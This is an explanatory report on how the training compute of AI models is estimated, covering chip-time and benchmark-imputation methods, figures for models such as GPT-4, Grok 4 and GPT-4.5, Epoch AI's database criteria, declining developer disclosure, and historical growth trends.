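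Erben and colleagues recommend the chip-time method for regulators. A regulator can ask for usage logs and measured utilization instead of guessing utilization, which is the hardest factor for outsiders to estimate. Cloud providers can help confirm the numbers, and developers tend to regard chip records as less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its training data. The method also covers unusual kinds of training, such as the simulated games behind AlphaGo Zero, without a new formula for each.

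However, a developer cannot tell from chip records which operations served which purpose. If a law counts only some parts of training, the developer needs to count operations to separate them, unless it runs each part on different chips. Chip time also excludes work on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as when another company's model generates synthetic data that the developer buys.

The European Commission lets developers use either method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The two Llama 2 estimates are well within the Commission's 30% margin of error, but a 1.7x gap would exceed it. A developer whose estimates differed by that much would have to find out which was wrong before relying on the lower one.

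## Estimates for models whose developers withhold the details

Neither method works directly for most of the best-known AI models, because their developers publish few of the inputs. Outsiders instead use leaked reports about hardware, executives' remarks about cost, and the models' test scores. Epoch AI used all of these for its list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Seven of the figures come from test scores alone. For another eight models, Epoch AI gives no figure and judges only that they passed the threshold.

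### Leaked hardware and training time

For GPT-4, estimators use the chip-time method with leaked inputs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI news publication, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, the A100's peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s and a utilization of 33% gives:

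25,000 × 95 × 86,400 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate is also 2.1 × 10^25. The utilization is a guess, and the usual range of 30% to 50% gives estimates from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a Substack post by tmychow, estimates GPT-4's training compute in two other ways. Reports that the model had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI had tended to use about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation, and 100 times GPT-3's total is 3 × 10^25. The post settles on 2.5 × 10^25. The agreement is reassuring, but if the reports about chips and parameters come from the same leak, they don't confirm each other.

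A statement by Inflection AI gives a separate check on the estimate for GPT-4. The company said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2.5, because Inflection had reported that much for its previous model, Inflection-2, and the new one scored better. If Epoch AI's reasoning is right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25.

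The evidence on Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is more public but still indirect. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the hardware xAI had, and statements by the company and Elon Musk. It was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, based on Grok 3's training resources and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled them up. An error in the Grok 3 inputs would therefore carry over to Grok 4. The hours match the usual total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP only if the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is above the typical 30–50%. At 40%, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, but the published statements aren't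 enough to tell which.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 from rental prices and again from the cost of owning and powering the chips, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is a check on the prices but not on the amount of compute.

### Cost divided by rental price

Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars with a formula that also works in reverse. If a developer reveals what a run cost, an outsider can divide by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, then continue as usual:

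training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, from its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out GPUs. The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10% above the AI Act's threshold. If Mistral paid 15% more per hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate drops to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

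Comments from Anthropic suggest only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, with a single estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, but does not list the price or utilization it assumed. At Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and 30% to 50% utilization, $20 million to $50 million buys between 7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 operations on H100s. Even at the lowest price and highest utilization, 1.0 × 10^26 operations would cost about $84 million, which is a generous reading of "a few tens of millions". Anthropic may have paid less than the market rate, however.

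What the developer includes in the cost also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it. Without the second remark, an outsider could not rule out that a more expensive teacher model had helped train it.

For Anthropic's next generation, Epoch AI had to extrapolate from an earlier model. It put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 and supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, at 5 × 10^25. Claude Opus 4 is larger, so Epoch AI gave it a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and a single estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Apart from the model's size, that estimate uses no information about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.

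### Benchmark imputation

When there are no usable reports about hardware or cost, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score carries some information about the compute behind it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores for many models whose training compute is known, on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).
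2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against training compute. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.
3. Find the unknown model's score on each curve and read off the compute at that point.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks, so that one odd score has little effect.

In its simplest form, the sigmoid can be turned around to give compute *C* directly from the score *p*, written as a fraction:

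log₁₀ *C* = *m* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *k*

Here *m* is the logarithm of the compute at which models score 50%, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. On an invented benchmark with *m* = 24 and *k* = 1.5, a model that scores 90% is estimated to have used 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the score from 50% to 53% increases the estimate by only 20%, while raising it from 94% to 97% triples it, from about 7 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. For the strongest models, a few lucky or unlucky answers can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

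Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and comparing the estimates with the true values. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% CI of 1.1 to 5.0. The table shows the cases Epoch AI lists. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
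|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

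A typical error of 2.2x is tolerable for most purposes. But the test could only use models with known compute, and the largest in the table was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The test therefore shows little about how well the method works on larger models, which are often the ones people want to know about.

Because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same score with less compute, curves fitted to older models overestimate the training compute of newer ones. The author tmychow assumes that compute efficiency improves fourfold a year. At that rate, imputation would overstate the compute of a model one year newer than the reference models by a factor of four. To reduce the problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others.

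GPT-4o may show this bias. Its imputed figure is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-4's, yet tmychow puts models of its generation at a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size. That range relies on Epoch AI's own estimate, which infers a model's size from the price and speed at which its developer serves it. If GPT-4o had 70 billion active parameters, a quarter of the number reported for GPT-4, it would have needed about 90 trillion training tokens to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times as many as GPT-4. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that the imputed figure is too high or the size estimate too low.

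Imputation fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their advantage comes from computation used while answering, which a curve fitted to ordinary models would attribute to training. Epoch AI also estimates that new reinforcement learning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with very roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though the figure varies by benchmark. For these reasons, Epoch AI gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists them as probably above 10^25 FLOP because their developers had the hardware and likely built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

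Video models rarely report scores on shared benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares them by eye and by user preference. Meta reported training Movie Gen with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had more computing power than Meta, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. This evidence is weak. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for Sora Turbo, a later version of Sora, so the true figure is about as likely to be below 10^25 as above.

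Studies of how compute affects test scores must also exclude imputed figures. The compute was calculated from the scores, so these points fall near the fitted curve even when the estimates are wrong, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Including them would also hide algorithmic progress, since the method assumes that each new model is about as efficient as the reference models. Epoch AI therefore records the estimation method for each model in its database, and researchers can filter out the imputed figures.

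### GPT-4.5: three methods, three answers

Estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ widely. Imputation gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. tmychow treats it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

The chip-time method can give a third estimate. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said that it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP. The cluster evidence came from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. Epoch AI thought the run had probably started in May and ended in September. It gave ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. It did not convert these to FLOP, but the conversion is simple.

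| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Benchmark imputation | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 63,000 H100s for 122 days at 40% | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days at 50% | 7.0 × 10^26 |

Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, the computation would match the imputed figure only if utilization were as low as 21%, and with the middle values utilization would have to be about 10%. The hardware evidence and the tenfold claim come from different sources, and both suggest a total above 2 × 10^26, so the imputed figure is probably too low.

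The likely explanation is that GPT-4.5 was well beyond the largest models with known compute, in the flat part of the curves, where scores barely rise. On the invented benchmark above, increasing compute from 6.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 adds about three points. The choice of reference models may also matter. Epoch AI's curves come from models at least as efficient as Llama 3, so if GPT-4.5 was less efficient than those, its scores would lead to an underestimate of its compute. When tmychow extrapolated from the Llama 3 models alone and assumed the tenfold increase, GPT-4.5's scores were on the trend or slightly above it.

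### GPT-5

Epoch AI concluded in a September 2025 article that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it gave no figure in FLOP. The argument assumes that until about September 2024, developers used some 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, and that after that, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also assumes that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, lacked both the time and the data to apply the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

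Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. It assumes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5, compared with $20 million and $2 million for a smaller model with the same performance. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, those budgets would buy about 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, and Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could, so the smaller figure is closer to a lower bound for GPT-5 than an estimate. Epoch AI also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-5 fits that pattern, it took less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

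The weak point in Epoch AI's estimate is the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. The bottom of its range for the first reasoning models, in September 2024, is 1% of GPT-4o's training compute. If reinforcement learning compute grew from that level at that pace, it would reach about 2 × 10^26 operations by GPT-5's release eleven months later, as much as all of GPT-4.5's training. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI having hit limits well before then. Even if GPT-5 is a small model, that doesn't establish the conclusion, because a developer can train a small model for a very long time.

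A very large GPT-5 is much easier to rule out. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that training it with 100 times GPT-4's compute, the usual increase between earlier generations, would have required about 800,000 H100s running for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total, which it also needed for serving users and running experiments.

### Models released in 2026

Few training compute figures are public for the newest models. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of findings still listed the training run for Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known and gave no figure for any 2026 model.

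The only available figures for GPT-6 Astra come from an Infobae report of 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 30% to 50% of peak, the total is between 2.3 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If they were twice as fast, it is between 4.6 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Both ranges depend on the report's figures for chips and days being correct, and a single news report isn't enough to narrow them.

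### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database to show how far off the recorded value could be. Each label stands for a 90% interval.

| Label | True value is probably within | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | Published figures, or one ordinary assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | 10x | Several unclear details, such as number format |
| Speculative | about 31x | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time, leaks or benchmark scores |

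Epoch AI's charts use a question mark for models whose estimates it rates Speculative. A 31x error in a training compute estimate equals more than two years of growth at the usual rate.

A confidence label can make a compute estimate look less certain than it is. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, that label puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's total, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's. The evidence for GPT-4 supports a much narrower range, unless the leak was wrong. As Epoch AI's *Records* explains, the label also covers parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A model with precisely known compute can therefore get a low-confidence label because its dataset size is unknown.

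The list of models above 10^25 uses different labels: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. GPT-4 is low-precision there, while Grok 3 is high-precision even though its estimate relies partly on statements from xAI. Combining the two sources therefore requires checking the notes on each model instead of matching labels by name.

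## The databases of AI models and declining disclosure

Many published charts of training compute draw on one database, which Epoch AI maintains. Growth rates calculated from it depend on which models Epoch AI includes and which developers release enough information for an estimate. Both have changed since the database began.

### Origin and search process

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled the first version, a list of 123 "milestone" models going back to 1952. The best-known earlier study, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, covered 15 models. Sevilla and colleagues looked for candidates in literature reviews, older datasets, histories of AI and the most-cited papers at top conferences. Each model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art.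 It also needed at least one sign of notability, such as more than 1,000 citations. Notability is harder to assess for recent work, so the researchers used their own judgement to choose models from 2020 onward. They warned that the dataset was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

Epoch AI now runs an automated Google search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to enter prominent releases such as GPT-4 within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The most recent entries are therefore disproportionately well-known models.

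Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last revised in February 2024, describes how staff checked entries at the time. Outside volunteers could submit models, and Epoch AI paid for reports of missing ones. A reviewer checked each submission, usually without redoing all the calculations. The checklist included whether the model used much more or much less compute than others from the same year. This check catches misplaced decimal points, but it also gives a genuine outlier more scrutiny than a wrong figure that fits the trend.

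Epoch AI's rules for including a model in its database are loose. The model must be reliably documented, learn from data, and have been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that learned, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical study of similar machines doesn't qualify because it involved no trained model. For a family of related models, Epoch AI prefers to enter the version that used the most compute.

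### The notability criteria

Only 1,128 models in the database, about 30%, count as notable. A model needs to meet just one of the criteria, which have changed, as the table shows.

| Criterion | 2022 study | Guide, early 2024 | Documentation, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Training cost | none | none | over $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
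| Use | deployed in a notable context | significant use | over one million monthly active users |
| State of the art | important advance | improvement on a recognized benchmark | best existing model for a task of genuine interest |
| History | historical importance | historical relevance | equivalent historical significance |
| Staff judgement | for models from 2020 on | none stated | any model as notable as the others |

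The higher citation bar excludes papers with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations unless they qualify in some other way. If Epoch AI applies it to both old and new entries, the sample loses some academic models, which tend to be small. It is unclear when the criteria changed, because none of the three updates in Epoch AI's changelog, from June 2024 to July 2025, concerns the citation bar or the cost criterion. In July 2026 the database's landing page still gave the old bar of 1,000 citations, and it included cost in one list of criteria but not in another.

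The cost criterion is measured in 2023 dollars, and the threshold is 1% of the most expensive model's cost once that cost exceeds $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which would put the threshold at $4.9 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model above that level is notable for its size alone, while a smaller one must qualify through citations, users or results. This matters for measuring growth because the criterion selects models partly by their training computation, and the threshold rises as the largest runs get more expensive.

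To meet the state-of-the-art criterion, a model normally needs a top score on a recognized benchmark. Epoch AI recognizes a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, or at least 10 submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. Epoch AI makes exceptions where no such benchmark exists, and it accepted GraphCast, a weather model, based on comparisons with other forecasting models in a weather database. Staff can also admit a model that meets none of the other criteria, for instance because it is unusually cheap for its performance on an important task.

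New models rarely have time to collect 5,000 citations, so most have to qualify as notable through cost, use or test results. Companies have an advantage on the first two. In Stanford University's 2025 figures, which use Epoch AI's data, companies produced 87 of 95 notable models and academia produced one. Industry does dominate, because few universities can afford a large training run, but the criteria may exaggerate its lead.

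Epoch AI also defines "frontier model" in two ways. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) and the landing page both count a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Its page about database records uses the top five instead, and marks 138 models as frontier. The choice can change the measured growth rate, so readers need to know which definition a study uses.

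### What the database covers and where it is thin

Of the 3,731 models in the database, 1,429 have a figure for training compute, or 38%. Other fields are fuller or emptier.

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of training chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

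More models have a compute figure than a training time because researchers can estimate compute by counting operations, without knowing how long training took. Some of the compute figures for closed models are estimates from leaks, costs and test scores, so developers published the figure for fewer than 38% of models.

Coverage is very uneven over time. In June 2026, only 215 of the database's 3,545 models were from before 2010. Epoch AI found most of those in textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so they are the models that later researchers remembered. The database had 131 language models from 2010 to 2018, about 16 a year, and 1,801 since then, more than 200 a year. The number of vision models rose less steeply, from 152 to 536. Epoch AI considers its coverage of both fields thorough since 2018, apart from the lag for new releases, and expects its coverage of specialized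 fields such as audio generation to be less complete.

### The same data under other names

Publications outside Epoch AI also use its data, including, according to Epoch AI, Our World in Data and *The Economist*. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a widely cited annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its notable models from a copy of the database dated 12 February 2026.

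Because these publications copy Epoch AI's database, their agreement with its growth figures does not confirm them. An error in the estimate for GPT-4 would appear in all of them. Small disagreements between the publications do not mean much either, because Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models, and two publications may have copied the database at different times. An independent check needs other evidence, such as figures that developers publish themselves, which are becoming rarer.

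### The decline in disclosure

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020, roughly as many notable models had open-source code as unreleased code, but by 2023 most had unreleased code. Outsiders can use training code to check a model's design and count its operations, although the code is not itself a measure of training compute.

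Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Both standard methods of estimating training compute use these figures as inputs.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, measured disclosure more directly. It scored companies that develop foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Nine of these concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the total including research, the hardware and the energy used.

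| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Companies that agreed to write their own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | not requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 14 of 19 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 7 of 23 |

The averages are a poor guide to how much disclosure changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write reports, which could include facts that had not been public before, and much of that year's rise came from this change. For 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of those, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score at 14. Comparing the same companies helps a little. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's centre for research on foundation models (CRFM), reports that seven of the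 nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. But Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, so part of its fall may reflect the company putting less effort into the index.

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed how much computation their final training runs used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored on none of the nine compute indicators, and Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each scored on one. DeepSeek came third with four, including its hardware and the length of its final run, which are enough for an outsider to try to estimate the run's chip-time.

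AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is one clear case of a company disclosing less than before. In 2024 it reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model, along with the model's energy use and emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new flagship, even though the company had the third-highest score overall.

Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the most compute-intensive models are also the most secretive about compute. Outsiders are therefore least likely to get the figures that matter most for a trend at the frontier. The finding is plausible, but it isn't fully independent either, because the ranking of models by size comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

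### Why developers withhold the figures

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

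Developers have commercial reasons to disclose less. If a developer publishes its compute and parameter count, rivals can use the usual rule of thumb to estimate how much data it used. They could then work out how it divides its budget between a bigger model and more data, a choice that companies spend heavily on experiments to get right. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies investing very large sums in chips and data centres see their compute as an advantage worth hiding. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, which gives them a further reason not to disclose their training data.

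OpenAI did not explain the safety argument. The usual version is that technical details help less careful developers build equally dangerous models. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a model's design or training method, but a much weaker one for withholding the total FLOP used in training. A developer who knows that a rival used 2 × 10^25 operations can estimate roughly how much money to raise, but learns very little about how to spend it.

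Stanford HAI argues that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit how companies develop models and verify their safety claims. Wan and colleagues also argue that investors and customers can't judge whether a model will pay for itself without knowing what it cost to build, which is very hard for outsiders to estimate.

IBM's answers are an example of what the public could learn from disclosure. The company put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for the search for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training and related experiments. Writer reported a total of $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Final pretraining was a fifth of IBM's total, while Wan and colleagues put the final run at about 80% of Writer's. This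 range is much wider than the 10% to 23% that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that openness is largely a company's own choice. That is true in that nothing stopped IBM from answering. But IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and IBM's $10 million project is far smaller than a frontier training run. Their example shows that a company can publish these figures and stay in business, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing the same.

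### What European regulators can see

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to much of the information the public lacks. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, information about its training data, the computational resources used to train it (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Officials must keep trade secrets in these documents confidential. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

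Regulators receive the documentation only when they ask for it, so the AI Office does not automatically have a compute figure for every model on the European market. The exception is that providers must notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose less to the public than to regulators. They must publish a summary of their training data, but not their training compute. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way of complying with the Act, are "encouraged to consider" publishing some of their documentation. By late 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full and xAI in part, while Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed. Wan and colleagues thought it too early for the code to have affected their scores. Releasing even rounded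 compute totals would let the Commission settle many arguments about the size of closed models, but the Act's confidentiality rules make that unlikely without the developers' consent.

### How missing models distort a trend

The missing models are not a random sample, so their absence can push an estimated growth rate up or down as well as make it less precise. The direction of the error depends on which models are missing and when.

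Estimates of growth are too low if the largest recent models are missing from the data. Suppose the computation used to train the largest model grows fivefold every year for five years, but in the fifth year its developer publishes nothing, and the largest model with a known figure used only as much as the previous year's. A line fitted to the logarithms of the five known figures gives growth of 3.6x a year instead of 5x. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible causes of an apparent slowdown in the largest systems.

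If the smaller recent models are missing from a database, the estimated growth rate is too high. Suppose that every year there is one large model and one trained with a tenth as much computation, and both figures grow fivefold a year. If outsiders know both figures for the first three years but only the large model's for the last two, one line fitted to all eight known points gives growth of 6.8x a year. Something similar can happen in practice, because journalists and researchers put more effort into estimating the computation used for famous models, and because Epoch AI adds less prominent models late.

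Gaps in the older data also affect the measured trend. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure papers from decades ago. A database that adds whatever its staff can find will gain small recent models but not small old ones, which lowers the recent end of the trend and makes growth look slower. If staff added little-cited papers evenly across all periods, the whole line would shift down without changing slope.

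At the frontier, the first kind of gap is more worrying. Epoch AI has no figures for 2026 models, so its frontier series effectively stopped with Grok 4 in July 2025. Even Grok 4's place at the top depends partly on which companies disclose information. xAI tied for the lowest transparency score among the companies that Wan and colleagues rated, but its public statements about its chips and training runs gave Epoch AI enough information for an estimate. A company that trained a larger model in the same months but disclosed nothing about its hardware would not appear in the series.

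Missing disclosures can also distort comparisons between countries. A chart in Stanford HAI's report shows American models using more training compute than Chinese ones, but the institute cautions that the recent comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their compute directly. The American figures are mainly estimates, and errors in them could make the difference look larger or smaller than it is.

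## Three periods of growth from the 1950s to the early 2020s

Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every two years, in line with the improvement of computer chips. Since then it has doubled about every six months. OpenAI first found this change in a 2018 study that it later extended, and a larger study found it again in 2022. The 2022 study also proposed a third period, starting in late 2015, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

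### OpenAI's 2018 study

For OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez collected 15 results from 2012 to 2017. They chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier that drew many researchers to neural networks, and the latest were the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Along the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5x a year. The total increase was more than 300,000x.

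OpenAI compared this growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law is often simplified to a doubling of computing speed. At that pace, compute would have grown by only 7x over the same years. The post originally used a doubling time of 18 months and a growth of 12x, according to the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, but both figures are tiny compared with 300,000x.

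Amodei and Hernandez counted only results that used a lot of compute, which favoured fast growth. They listed the original Transformer separately, among results that needed only modest compute. By their figures, AlphaGo Zero, which came out four months after the Transformer, used nearly 20,000 times as much compute.

In 2019 OpenAI added older results to its analysis, going back to the perceptron, an early learning machine. From 1959 to 2012 training compute doubled about every two years, and the field's booms and busts barely affected that rate. The older estimates are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Errors of that size matter less over such a long span, because fifty years at this rate contain 25 doublings and a tenfold error at one end changes that count by just over three.

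### The 2022 study

Sevilla and colleagues studied about eight times as many models as OpenAI did and measured growth separately for different years and groups of models. To get the intervals below, they drew 1,000 random samples of the models and fitted a line to each sample. They also multiplied each compute figure by a random factor between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

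| Years and models | Models in the fit | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009, all | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010–2022, all | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) | 4.4x |
| 2010–2022, without large-scale models | 77 | 5.6 (5.1–6.2) | 4.4x |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale only | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3x |

The doubling time for large-scale models is the least stable estimate. Another fit in the same paper, with 19 models in the group, gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval that extends to 25.6 months.

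When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, which agrees fairly well with OpenAI's estimate. For December 2017 to February 2022 they got 4.5 months. Yet a single trend line fitted to the whole span gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either part.

This is possible because the two shorter lines don't meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later years starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The earlier years end with several extremely large models, which make that line steeper, and the later years begin with many ordinary ones. The single line is less steep than either because it also covers the drop between them.

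### Separating the large-scale models

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, looking for points far above the rest of the chart. They then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce their choice, and settled on a score for each model:

Z = (log₁₀ *C* − *m*) / *s*

Here *C* is the model's training compute in FLOP, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ *C* among models published within two years of it. A model counts as large-scale if Z is at least 0.76. For example, if *m* were 20 and *s* were 1.5, the cutoff for log₁₀ *C* would be 20 + 0.76 × 1.5 = 21.14, or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

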